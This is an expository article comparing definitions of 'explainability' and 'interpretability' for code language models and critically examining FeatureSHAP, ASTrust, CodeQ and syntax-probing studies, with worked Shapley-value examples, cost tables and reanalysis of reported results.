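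The name "mechanistic interpretability" also ties interpretability to the inside of a model. In 2016, Lipton asked whether interpretability means a low-level mechanistic understanding. Atakishiyev and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of a language model's inner workings and contrast it with local explainability, which explains individual predictions. Palacio and colleagues use "explainability" for inner mechanisms, so by their definitions the same research should be called "mechanistic explainability".

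### The ISO/IEC definitions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability in their joint standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). An AI system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a form that people understand. An explanation should answer the question "why", without arguing that the decision was the best one. The standard lists explainability among the properties of trustworthy AI, along with robustness and transparency, but has no heading for interpretability. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, adopted the definition later that year and noted that people often use interpretability to mean the same thing.

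The March 2025 draft of a later ISO/IEC technical specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), acknowledges the inconsistent terminology and makes explainability the umbrella term for whatever enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. An explanation expresses those reasons in a form people can understand. An interpretation is the understanding a person reaches, either from an explanation or from direct observation. These definitions separate communicating from understanding and don't tie either word to a level of access.

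According to the draft, an explanation can express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. (Research on code models usually uses the word more narrowly, to mean a small set of input tokens.) A justification gives enough information to reach the same decision, whether or not that information affected the system. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be a justification but not a rationale.

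For code models, the most useful part of the draft is its distinction between two kinds of "black box". A *closed box* is a system from which a program can obtain only outputs. An *opaque box* is a system that lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning that its structure or content doesn't show its decision process in an intelligible way. According to the draft, access alone doesn't make a system intrinsically interpretable, since people usually can't make sense of a structure with millions of parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder, whose weights are public, is therefore open but opaque, while a three-rule model behind a paid service would be closed but not opaque. Rudin makes the same distinction between proprietary and incomprehensible black boxes.

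### Access as the dividing line

Vitale and colleagues give linear regression as the classic interpretable method, because each coefficient shows how much an input feature contributes to the prediction. They apply the same idea to a study by Rishab Sharma and colleagues, which examined the attention weights of a BERT model trained on code to find which categories of token, such as identifiers or separators, receive the most attention. Vitale and colleagues argue that an interpretable method helps when people can examine the model's structure and parameters and trace patterns in the input to outputs through an understandable decision process. Explainable methods instead explain the outputs of a complex black box, even if the model's owner reveals nothing about its internals.

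The attention study extends this usage beyond Rudin's. Rudin would not call a BERT model interpretable just because someone can read its weights, and the ISO/IEC draft would classify the model as opaque. She treats interpretability as a property of the model itself, whereas Vitale and colleagues also use the term for methods that examine parts of a model nobody can understand as a whole.

The best reason to draw the line at access to the model's internals is that anyone can check it. A developer can test whether a method needs that access by trying to run it on a service that returns only text. The definitions of Palacio and colleagues require more judgement, since programmers could reasonably disagree about whether a syntax category such as Scope is an understandable concept.

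The distinction also matters in practice. Vitale and colleagues point out that commercial programming tools such as GitHub Copilot are built on language models and that people typically access modern models through paid interfaces. They don't report how many developers depend on closed models, but those who do can't use a method that reads attention weights. If "explainable" reliably meant "works on text alone", these developers could use the label to find methods worth trying.

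### How FeatureSHAP works

FeatureSHAP builds on earlier methods that change an input and compare the resulting outputs. LIME fits a simple model to the effects of many small changes. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which credits each member of a team with the average amount they add to the team's result, over every order in which the team could have assembled. In SHAP, the members are parts of the input and the result is the model's prediction. TokenSHAP applies this to language models by deleting tokens from a prompt and measuring how similar the new answer is to the original.

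Scores for single tokens are hard to read. If a prompt describes a task, adds a rule about letter case and defines which letters count as vowels, TokenSHAP spreads its scores over dozens of word fragments. To get one score for each of the three requirements, Vitale and colleagues designed FeatureSHAP to treat larger pieces of the input, which they call features, as the members of the team. It has three replaceable components: a splitter, a modifier and a comparator.

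The splitter divides the input into features. Every part of the input must belong to exactly one feature, the wording must not change, and each feature should be a coherent unit for the task. For prompts in ordinary language, Vitale and colleagues use another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with a few worked examples. The program then joins the pieces and checks that they reproduce the original text exactly. For source code, a parser separates the function's declaration from its top-level statements. This rule splits `countCharts` into four features: the `def` line, `count = 0`, the whole loop and `return count`. The comparison `letter == character` is inside the loop, so it doesn't get its own score.

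GPT-4.1-mini can divide the same prompt differently from run to run, so Vitale and colleagues ran it ten times on each prompt in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. On average, the most frequent division appeared in 86% of the runs. All ten runs agreed for at least half of the prompts, but in the worst case the most frequent division appeared only twice. They also compared the model's divisions of 400 prompts with those made by one of them. On two standard measures of disagreement, where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.121 and 0.128, while cutting at the end of each sentence scored 0.259 and 0.281. Another person might divide the prompts differently, and Shapley values depend on which pieces are used.

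The modifier then produces new versions of the input, in this study by deleting one or more features, and the model generates an output for each version. Deletion follows the logic of the Shapley value, which compares a team with and without a member. However, it can leave a prompt that no developer would write, such as a list of restrictions without a task, and Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that the model may then behave unrealistically.

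The comparator measures how similar each new output is to the original one, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. For generated code, FeatureSHAP uses CodeBLEU, which combines measures of overlap in text, syntax trees and the flow of data between variables. For summaries, it uses BERTScore, which compares the meaning of texts using their embeddings. The reference is the model's own first output, not a correct solution. If the model wrote `letter == string` by mistake, FeatureSHAP would show which parts of the prompt led to the faulty function without indicating that it was faulty.

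Vitale and colleagues rely on the standard definition of the Shapley value. If *F* is the set of all *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*S* runs over every set of features that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. In FeatureSHAP, *v*(*S*) is the similarity between the original output and the output for a prompt that keeps only the features in *S*. The difference in square brackets is the similarity gained by adding feature *i* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

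### A worked example with three features

In this invented example, a prompt has three parts:

- A: "Write a Python function that counts how often a character occurs in a string."
- B: "Go through the letters one by one in a loop."
- C: "This is for a school project."

With the full prompt, the model writes `countCharts`. With A alone, it uses Python's built-in `count` method, and the result has a similarity of 0.5 to the original. With B alone, it writes a loop that prints letters, which scores 0.2. C never changes anything, and an empty prompt scores 0.

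| Parts kept | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 1.0 |
| A and C | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.2 |
| A, B and C | 1.0 |

Adding A to an empty prompt raises the similarity by 0.5. Adding it to B raises the similarity by 0.8, adding it to C by 0.5, and adding it to B and C by 0.8. With three features, the formula gives the first and last of these gains a weight of one third and the two in the middle a weight of one sixth:

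$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.8) = 0.65$$

The same calculation for B gives

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) = 0.35$$

C gets 0 because adding it never changes the score. A alone scores 0.5 and B alone scores 0.2, a total of 0.7, but together they score 1.0. The Shapley value divides the extra 0.3 equally, so each gets 0.15 on top of its own score.

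The three values add up to 1 because the full prompt scores 1 and the empty prompt scores 0. With real code, the empty prompt would often score more than 0, since two unrelated Python functions usually share some text and syntax. FeatureSHAP scales its attributions to a total of 1, so a developer can read them as percentages. In one example from the paper, two parts of a prompt account for about 78% of the total.

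The percentages don't show how the parts work together. If A alone had scored 0.65 and B alone 0.35, the Shapley values would be the same, although neither part would depend on the other. In the example above, removing B halves the original similarity, although B's share is 35% and B alone achieves very little. A developer deciding whether to delete B would want to know this.

A low attribution also needs to be interpreted with care. Vitale and colleagues suggest that either the model ignored the requirement, which may mean a fault in the code, or the requirement was unnecessary because the model would have written the same code without it. A third possibility is that the requirement led to a small but important change. Suppose the prompt also asks the function to ignore case. The model might change only `letter == character` to `letter.lower() == character.lower()`. CodeBLEU would score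 the two functions as very similar, so the requirement would probably get a low attribution. Yet only the changed function would count the "B" in "Banana" when a user searches for "b".

Vitale and colleagues don't use test results as the comparator because a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish the original function from the new one if both fail their tests. They accept that other measures of similarity might give different attributions, but they didn't test any because of the resources required. One option would be to run both functions on the same inputs and compare their outputs, which works even if neither function is correct.

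### Sampling and cost

The number of combinations doubles with every additional feature. In an example from Vitale and colleagues, the splitter groups a 200-token prompt into 8 features, which reduces the number of combinations from 2<sup>200</sup> to 256. Computing exact values would still require running the model on 255 altered prompts. FeatureSHAP can instead use Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates the values from a random selection of combinations.

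In their experiments, Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to zero and kept only the feature combinations they call essential. This left an average of about seven altered prompts per task for code generation and about five for summarisation. They don't specify which combinations are essential, but such small numbers would fit leaving out one feature at a time.

That procedure would work well in the invented example. Removing A lowers the similarity by 0.8, removing B lowers it by 0.5, and removing C has no effect. Scaled to a total of 1, the attributions are about 0.62, 0.38 and 0, close to the exact values. The procedure would work badly for a prompt that states the same requirement twice. Removing either statement alone would change nothing, so both would score zero, whereas the exact formula would divide the credit between them. Such repetition is common in prompts, for instance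 when a description and a function signature give the same information.

The paper isn't entirely consistent about sampling. It gives a sampling ratio of zero for the experiments, but the tests with irrelevant sentences exclude inputs with more than 12 features so that exact values remain feasible to compute. The cost study, which the 2026 journal version adds to the December 2025 preprint, clearly uses the small samples. Vitale and colleagues drew 400 programming tasks from BigCodeBench and 400 functions to summarise from CodeSearchNet. They ran FeatureSHAP and TokenSHAP on each with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and with GPT-4.1-nano, a small closed model.

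| Average per explanation | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation: altered prompts | 7 | 142 |
| Code generation: time with GPT-4.1-nano | 15 s | 51 s |
| Code generation: time with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 14 s | 58 s |
| Code generation: price with GPT-4.1-nano | $0.002 | $0.015 |
| Summarisation: altered prompts | 5 | over 120 |
| Summarisation: time across the four models | 1.5–3.4 s | 9–28 s |
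| Summarisation: price with GPT-4.1-nano | under $0.0002 | $0.005 |

For code generation, FeatureSHAP needs about one twentieth as many altered prompts as TokenSHAP but still takes more than a quarter as long with GPT-4.1-nano. The splitter's call to GPT-4.1-mini and the CodeBLEU comparisons probably account for part of this gap, since the measurements include both. For summarisation, a parser splits the input without calling a model, and the explanations are much faster and cheaper to produce.

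These figures support the claim that a developer could afford an explanation for a single function. Exact Shapley values would cost more, since a prompt with eight features would require 255 altered prompts, about 36 times the average in the study. The prices are also for a small model, and the same procedure would cost more with a larger model that has a higher price per token.

### Methods that fit neither definition

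Vitale and colleagues apply their definitions inconsistently when they classify other methods for code models. They define explainable methods as the post hoc ones, but they classify ASTrust as an interpretability method, along with two more methods by Palacio and colleagues: doCode, which uses causal inference, and CodeQ, which looks for the smallest set of input tokens responsible for a prediction. All three analyse a model after training, and Vitale and colleagues even call doCode a "post-hoc interpretability approach".

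The classification makes more sense if it is based on access. Vitale and colleagues object that each of the three methods requires either internal states or token-level confidence scores, which prevents its use on many closed models. But that requirement doesn't make them interpretable methods by the paper's own definition. ASTrust needs more than the text that FeatureSHAP works with, but it uses only output probabilities, so using it doesn't involve inspecting the model directly.

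Grey-box methods, which need token probabilities but not weights, have no obvious place in a division into inside and outside. Post hoc analysis can also be done from inside. The ISO/IEC draft defines a post hoc explanation by when it is built, so a study of hidden states after training is post hoc even though it requires full access to the model. So is the attention study that Vitale and colleagues give as an example of interpretability.

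The paper then distinguishes the two terms in a second way. Interpretability means understanding how models make predictions, and explainability concerns why specific predictions occur and how they relate to human reasoning. This is nearly the reverse of NIST's wording, in which explainability concerns how a system made a decision and interpretability concerns why. The second distinction also changes how some methods should be classified. CodeQ tries to find the tokens responsible for a specific prediction, and the local trees of ASTrust relate specific code to constructs that programmers use, so both should count as explainability. Yet the paper classifies both as interpretability in the same passage.

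FeatureSHAP would count as interpretability rather than explainability under the definitions of Palacio and colleagues, because it connects a model's output with requirements that a developer wrote and understands, and it doesn't explore the model's layers. Whichever label is used, FeatureSHAP and ASTrust are both concept-mapping methods. FeatureSHAP scores parts of the input by their influence on the output, while ASTrust scores parts of the code by the model's confidence in them.

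## Treating the two words as synonyms, and why usage stays inconsistent

Other researchers treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. Palacio and colleagues did so in 2023, when they introduced ASTxplainer, the forerunner of ASTrust. The argument for this usage is that the label doesn't change the method or its evidence. The parameter list of `countCharts` gets a score of 0.23 from the mean of its token probabilities whether we call the score an explanation or an interpretation, and the same objections apply.

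Widely used definitions also make the words hard to separate. Tim Miller's 2017 survey of research on explanation does not distinguish between them. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) adopts Miller's definition of interpretability, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". By this definition, a code model's choice of `character` is interpretable to the extent that a programmer can understand what caused it, and programmers usually need an explanation to do so.

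Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) adopts this definition and observes that it appears to link interpretability with explanation. Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025) also adopt it in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, the first version of the CodeQ paper, where interpretability is the ability to explain a model's code predictions in terms that a human understands. Under this definition, a model is interpretable when somebody can explain it, so using the two words for different kinds of method requires an additional convention.

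Some researchers object to using the two words interchangeably, which the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls a misuse. The survey treats interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, anything a model does to clarify its internal functions. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) also holds that interpretability differs greatly from explaining a predictor, because an explanation presents information that would otherwise stay hidden, often in simplified form.

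The difference they defend is real, since a person can follow a list of three rules unaided but needs help to follow a code model. Rudin's advice to prefer interpretable models depends on that difference. But a writer can state it in a sentence without giving the two words separate meanings. The 2019 survey doesn't keep the words apart either, since it defines interpretability as an ability to explain or provide meaning.

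### How people use the words

In the ASTrust paper, Palacio and colleagues remark that the literature defines explainability and interpretability inconsistently. They cite *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022), which itself distinguishes the two terms.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people in industry and academia between December 2023 and September 2024. All had worked with language-processing models and methods for explaining them. Each interviewee defined "interpretability" and "explainability" and compared them. Seven called the words interchangeable. Ten tied interpretability to the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any specific output, and ten tied explainability to the model's outputs and decisions.

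The groups of seven and ten overlap, since at least two of the people who called the words interchangeable also tied interpretability to the model itself. Someone can apparently accept either word in conversation and still see a difference between them.

Most of these interviewees use the words much as Vitale and colleagues do, and in nearly the opposite way from the ASTrust paper. A developer who learned the words from that majority would wrongly expect ASTrust, as an "interpretability method", to look inside the model.

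Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from their small sample, for which they contacted 94 experts. The interviewees' projects included hate-speech detection and matching résumés to jobs, so the results are weak evidence about researchers who study code models. They also found that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than researchers, but only five of the interviewees they list were at universities.

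In their literature review, Dhaini and colleagues found that some publications give both words the same definition, while others distinguish between them but disagree on what each means. Most of the interviewees wanted common definitions. To keep the presentation simple, Dhaini and colleagues use "explainability" for both ideas in the rest of their paper.

### One method under three vocabularies

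The tree-based scores of Palacio and colleagues show that the words used to describe a method can change while the method stays almost the same. ASTxplainer and ASTrust both combine token probabilities at the nodes of a syntax tree.

In 2023 Palacio and colleagues called ASTxplainer an explainability method. They defined its central function, which maps the model's space to human concepts, under the heading "interpretability function" but called it an "explainability function" in the surrounding text. This usage is consistent if the two words are synonyms.

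In 2024 Palacio and colleagues called ASTrust an interpretability method, since they now kept "explainability" for the exploration of inner mechanisms.

In December 2025, Vitale and colleagues also classified ASTrust as interpretability work, but they used the word differently. They wrote that FeatureSHAP advances explainability because it attributes outputs to meaningful features rather than tokens. Under the 2024 definitions, that would be a reason to call it interpretability. They also criticized most existing techniques for staying at the level of tokens or parts of tokens, which describes ASTrust poorly, since it is meant to relate tokens to syntax.

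The label for the same procedure changed between 2023 and 2024, and the new label had taken on a different meaning by 2025. Denys Poshyvanyk co-wrote the ASTxplainer, ASTrust and FeatureSHAP papers.

### Documented causes and guesses

Usage stays inconsistent partly because some authors choose definitions to suit a single paper. Palacio and colleagues separated the two words for ASTrust, and Dhaini and colleagues settled on one term for their paper. Papers also inherit definitions that conflict. The ASTrust paper separates the two words, but it adapts its idea of interpretability from Doshi-Velez and Kim, Christoph Molnar, and Miller, who doesn't separate them.

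Papers also disagree about which term answers "how?" and which answers "why?". *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI in decision-making, cites a definition of an explanation as an answer to "why" questions, but concludes that interpretability answers "why?" and explainability answers "how?". The ASTrust paper also links interpretability with "why", whereas Vitale and colleagues link it with "how" and explainability with "why".

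Both assignments can seem natural because "why" is ambiguous. Someone who asks why a model wrote `character` may want to know what happened in the network, or may want a reason that makes sense to a programmer. The papers assign the questions differently, but attributing that difference to this ambiguity is an inference.

Other causes are guesses, because nobody in these studies has asked authors why they chose their terms. Researchers may choose a label partly to set a new method apart from an older one. "Explainability" does this for FeatureSHAP, but Vitale and colleagues don't give that as their reason for using it. Inconsistency may also have few consequences for authors. The ASTxplainer and CodeQ papers list both words among their keywords, so a search for either will find them, and changing the label wouldn't change their experimental results.

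### CodeQ: finding influential tokens and naming them

CodeQ searches for the parts of the input that a prediction depended on and expresses them as concepts that programmers know. The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" are supposed to keep these two aims separate. In the first version of the paper, Palacio and colleagues call the search technique an explainability method that yields interpretability insights. In the current version, *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) present all of CodeQ as an interpretability framework.

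The search technique comes from Keyon Vafa and colleagues. Its goal is a rationale, the smallest set of earlier tokens that leads the model to the same prediction as the full context:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} |r| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{w'} P_\theta(w' \mid w_r) = w_t$$

Here *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token to explain, *r* is a set of earlier positions, *w*<sub>*r*</sub> contains the tokens at those positions, and |*r*| is the number of positions. The condition requires *w*<sub>*t*</sub> to be the model's most probable next token given only *w*<sub>*r*</sub>. A context of 500 tokens has 2<sup>500</sup> subsets, so no program can check them all.

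CodeQ uses a greedy search instead. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever token raises the probability of *w*<sub>*t*</sub> the most:

$$j_k = \arg\max_{j < t,\; j \notin r_k} P_\theta\big(w_t \mid w_{\{j\} \cup r_k}\big), \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k \cup \{j_k\}$$

*r*<sub>*k*</sub> is the set after *k* steps, *j* runs over all earlier positions not yet in it, and *j*<sub>*k*</sub> is the position the search adds next. The search can stop once the chosen tokens are enough for the model to predict *w*<sub>*t*</sub>.

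As an invented example, suppose the model has written `if letter ==` and then `character`, and that each name is a single token. The search first gives the model one earlier token at a time. The probability of writing `character` next is 0.20 with only `character` from the parameter list, 0.10 with only `==`, and lower with any other token. The search keeps `character` and tries adding each remaining token. Adding `==` raises the probability to 0.55, which makes `character` the most probable next token, so the rationale is `character` and `==`.

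The greedy method never removes a token it has chosen, so it can miss the smallest set. If two other tokens would have been enough together but neither was the best on its own, the search may end with three or more tokens.

A second difficulty is that a code model is trained mostly on complete text up to the point of prediction, so its response to `character` and `==` alone could be erratic. Khati and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model before they explain it. For Python, they train the 110-million-parameter model codeparrot-small for another 60,000 steps on its original data while randomly dropping tokens at a rate of 0.5. The rationales then describe the fine-tuned model, which may differ from the original.

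### From tokens to categories

In the paper's example, a model has just written `else`, and the search returns seven tokens: `Python`, `if`, `If`, a line break, `self`, `context` and `=`. Palacio and colleagues point out in the first version that `if` and `If` come from the natural-language part of the input, not from a conditional in the code. A list of tokens alone would not show this, and a programmer would be glad to see `if` in it because an `else` normally follows an `if`.

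The mapping step makes it visible by labeling each token. CodeQ takes labels for Python code from the syntax tree and labels natural language by part of speech, such as noun or verb. It then groups the labels into broader categories, such as loops, conditionals and punctuation, and groups those into still broader ones.

In matrix form, a snippet of *T* tokens starts with a *T*-by-*T* table that records which tokens belong to the rationale of which others. The mapping turns it into a table of concepts by concepts:

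$$\phi_{[T \times T]} \to \phi_{[|C| \times |C|]}$$

|*C*| is the number of concepts. In the invented example, the new table would record that an identifier and an operator influenced an identifier. This is easier to compare across programs, but it loses the order of the tokens and the names themselves. If the model had relied on `string` instead of `character`, the table would look the same.

CodeQ produces a global explanation by summarizing these tables with an average, a median or another statistic. Khati and colleagues built four sets of 100 Python prompts. Depending on the set, each prompt contains a function signature with part of its body, a description with the signature and body, a description with only the signature, or a description alone. They sampled 30 results per prompt, for a total of 12,000 sequences. Because these sequences come from 400 prompts, they provide less information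 about the variety of Python code than sequences from 12,000 different prompts would.

### Is the greedy search cheaper?

Khati and colleagues prefer greedy search to KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP values, partly because greedy search takes less compute. They estimate that KernelSHAP needs about 2*p* + 2,048 model calls for a context of *p* tokens, or 3,048 for 500 tokens. For greedy search, they say only that the computation grows with *t* × *p*, where *t* is now the number of tokens in the rationale.

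The exact number is easy to count. The first step tries 500 tokens, the next 499, and so on:

$$500 + 499 + \dots + (500 - t + 1) = 500t - \frac{t(t-1)}{2}$$

Greedy search takes 2,985 calls to find a rationale of six tokens, slightly fewer than KernelSHAP, but 3,479 calls to find one of seven, which is more than KernelSHAP. The paper's own rationale for `else` has seven tokens. Greedy search does better with short contexts. For a context of 100 tokens, KernelSHAP would need 2,248 calls, and greedy search needs fewer for rationales of up to 25 tokens.

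Greedy search may be faster in practice because it runs the model on a handful of tokens at a time rather than hundreds, but the number of calls doesn't establish this for long inputs. Users can also give KernelSHAP a smaller budget than the one in the formula.

### What the global results support

Khati and colleagues argue that categories turn noisy token data into a clear signal. Their main evidence is a fall in Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its possible outcomes:

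$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of outcome *i*. The paper compares the entropy of the rationale tokens with that of the categories.

| Prompts | Tokens (bits) | Categories (bits) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and partial body | 18.18 | 9.74 | −46.4% |
| Description, signature and body | 20.83 | 9.95 | −52.2% |
| Description and signature | 20.89 | 9.98 | −52.2% |
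| Description only | 19.82 | 9.93 | −49.9% |

The abstract gives the reduction as over 50%. The reduction exceeds 50% on only two of the four sets, and the average is 50.2%.

Even a larger fall would be weak evidence, because merging outcomes can never raise entropy. For example, if the tokens `for`, `if`, `count` and an opening bracket are equally common, their entropy is 2 bits. Splitting them into any two pairs lowers it to 1 bit, a 50% reduction, even if the pairs make no sense. To show that syntax categories capture something about the model, the study would need to compare them with random groups of the same sizes.

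The reported entropy values are puzzling. The paper's results table for the first set of prompts lists 30 categories, and a distribution over 30 outcomes can't have an entropy above about 4.9 bits. Even if the calculation used all 900 pairs of categories, the limit would be 9.8 bits, below three of the four reported values. An entropy of 20.89 bits would require at least 1.9 million different tokens, far more than an ordinary tokenizer's vocabulary. The values must have been calculated over something other than what the paper describes.

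A second argument for categories is that the median probability rises about sixfold, from below 0.012 for tokens to around 0.07 for categories. Khati and colleagues attribute this to the collective influence of the tokens in a category, but a median doesn't add their probabilities together. A category's median can be higher just because common tokens count for more in it, or because the two calculations treat zeros differently.

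Their best-known finding is that codeparrot-small relies on shallow syntax more than on program logic. In the table of results for the first set of prompts, the search selected structural tokens about 69,000 times per trial and "expression" tokens about 117,000 times, but loops only 261 times and conditionals 328 times. The running text gives different figures, with the structural category the most frequent by a wide margin, whereas the most frequent category in the table is "errors", with 180,000. Loops and conditionals are rare in both the table and the text.

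However, a category of token can be selected rarely without being neglected. `countCharts` contains one `for` and one `if` but eleven uses of a name, so even a search that picked tokens at random would select names far more often. Testing for neglect would require comparing the counts with how often each category occurs in the input. If anything, the median probabilities, 0.092 for loops and 0.064 for structural tokens, suggest the opposite of neglect.

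The analysis of influence between categories has a similar problem. Khati and colleagues report that the model generates loops mainly from loop tokens already present, but in their ten-by-ten tables, loops are not the strongest influence on loops for any of the four sets of prompts. With a signature and partial body, for instance, punctuation scores 0.088 and loops score 0.069. Assertions fit the pattern better, as they are the strongest influence on other assertions in all four tables, with values from 0.264 to 0.410.

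CodeQ gives a less surprising result for BART-large, a 400-million-parameter model that the study used to write unit tests for Java methods. The method under test had the most influence on the generated test, with an average of 0.5, followed by its signature at 0.22 and the class at 0.14. A programmer would have guessed this order, which suggests that the approach can recover an obvious dependence. This is a reasonable first check.

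### Labels for six methods

The table below applies the ASTrust and FeatureSHAP papers' definitions to six methods. One is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to test whether a model's hidden states contain information about properties such as syntax. Anyone who treats "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms could use either label for every row.

| Method | Definitions in the ASTrust paper | Definitions in the FeatureSHAP paper | Neutral description |
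|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues' attention study | Explainability | Interpretability | Mechanism-exposing |
| Probing | Explainability, though the paper calls it interpretability | Interpretability | Mechanism-exposing |
| LIME and SHAP applied to tokens | Neither, though the paper lists both under interpretability | Explainability | Neither; they score input tokens |
| ASTrust | Interpretability | Unclear, though the paper calls it interpretability | Concept-mapping |
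| CodeQ | Interpretability | Unclear, though the paper calls it interpretability | Concept-mapping |
| FeatureSHAP | Interpretability | Explainability | Concept-mapping |

The two papers give the same label to ASTrust and CodeQ, but for different reasons. CodeQ counts as concept-mapping because its search uses only output probabilities. It shows which tokens were enough for a prediction without tracing how the layers used them.

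A paper can avoid these problems by stating where its method's evidence comes from, which concepts the explanation uses, how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers and what access to the model the method needs.

| | ASTrust | CodeQ | FeatureSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Probability of each token | Probability of a token given selected parts of its context | Change in the output after deleting parts of the input |
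| Concepts | Syntax-tree nodes and ten categories | Syntax categories and parts of speech; for Java tests, parts of the class | Parts of a prompt, or statements in a function |
| Scope | One snippet or a dataset | One token or a dataset | One output |
| Access | Token probabilities | Weights for fine-tuning, then token probabilities | Input and output text |

As the first row shows, ASTrust reports how predictable a piece of code was, while CodeQ looks for the earlier text that made it predictable.

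## Finding programming concepts inside the model

ASTrust, CodeQ and FeatureSHAP describe a model in terms that programmers know, but none of them examines its layers. Methods that do examine the layers have difficulty describing the model in those terms, because the layers contain only numbers. For example, CodeBERT, an early code model, represents each token in each layer as a list of 768 numbers.

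Some researchers therefore treat exposing mechanisms and mapping predictions to concepts as a single aim. They hold that people understand a mechanism only when they can describe its parts in concepts they already have. Kim and colleagues' concept vectors follow this view. Under the ASTrust paper's definitions, such methods would count as explainability because they examine the model's internals, and as interpretability because they relate those internals to concepts people know.

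Showing that a model has learned a programming concept requires evidence of three things, because evidence of one doesn't establish the others. Suppose a researcher reports that a model "knows" `character` is a parameter when it writes `if letter == character`. The model's hidden states must contain that information. The model must also use it, so that altering the information would alter the output. Finally, whatever the researcher found must match what programmers mean by a parameter, and not just something that often accompanies one, such as a name that follows an opening bracket.

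### Probing for the syntax tree

The first probes for code models, small classifiers trained on hidden states, predicted simple properties such as program length. By 2022, researchers were trying to recover the syntax tree.

Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, studied CodeBERT and a related model, GraphCodeBERT. They measured the distance between two tokens by counting the edges between them in the tree. In `countCharts`, `for` and `in` both sit directly under the for-statement, so they are two edges apart. The probe is a matrix *B*, which training adjusts until distances between hidden states match distances in the tree:

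$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{\text{tree}}(w_i, w_j)$$

Here *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hidden state of token *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. For Python, the rank correlation between predicted and real distances reached 0.85 in CodeBERT's fifth layer and 0.86 in GraphCodeBERT's. It was 0.60 for embeddings that had not passed through any layer, so much of a tree's shape can be predicted from the tokens alone. For example, a `for` usually has an `in` close by, whatever the program does.

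Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022), in *AST-Probe*, recovered whole trees, including the names of the nodes. Their method has three steps:

1. A program turns the tree into a list with one number for each gap between neighbouring tokens. The number is the height of the lowest node that covers both tokens, after a preparatory step that gives every node at most two branches. For `count = count + 1`, the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Two more lists record the names of the nodes.
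2. The probe projects each token's 768 numbers onto a space of 128 dimensions and learns to predict the three lists from the tokens' positions there.
3. A program rebuilds the tree by cutting at the largest predicted number, then at the largest in each remaining piece. In the example, it first separates `count` from `= count + 1`.

They trained the probe on 20,000 snippets per language and tested it on 4,000. A predicted node counted as correct only if it had the right name and covered the right tokens. The F1 score below combines the share of predicted nodes that were correct with the share of real nodes the probe found.

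| Model | Training text | F1 for Python |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | Code and its documentation, with data flow | 0.75 |
| CodeBERT | Code and its documentation | 0.75 |
| CodeT5 | Code and its documentation | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa | English books and Wikipedia | 0.68 |
| CodeBERTa | Code and its documentation | 0.67 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | None for the layers | 0.37 |
| CodeBERT's embeddings only | No layers | 0.36 |

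The model with random layers is a control, because a probe can learn to parse code by itself instead of reading out what a model has learned. A probe on this model scores 0.37, about half of GraphCodeBERT's score, so the rest of that score depends on trained layers.

RoBERTa's score is harder to interpret. It never trained on a code collection, yet it does slightly better than CodeBERTa, which did. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado conclude that RoBERTa captures some of the syntax of code. Another possibility is that the probe relies on general information about which tokens belong together, which a model can learn from English. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, also warn that the regular, repetitive syntax of code can inflate a probe's accuracy. (This is Arushi Sharma, not the Rishab Sharma of the attention study.)

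Wan and colleagues ran another test that avoids the problem because it uses no trained probe. They cut each program wherever neighbouring tokens had the most dissimilar attention patterns, and compared the resulting tree with the real one. One attention head in GraphCodeBERT's eighth layer produced trees with an F1 score of 51 out of 100. Trees that always branch to the right, as much real code does, scored 26.

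These results are good evidence that the hidden states contain information about syntax. Programmers will recognise the concepts because the labels come from a parser. But neither study altered the information to see whether the output changed. Probe scores therefore cannot rule out that CodeBERT would predict missing tokens just as well if someone erased the syntax tree from its fifth layer.

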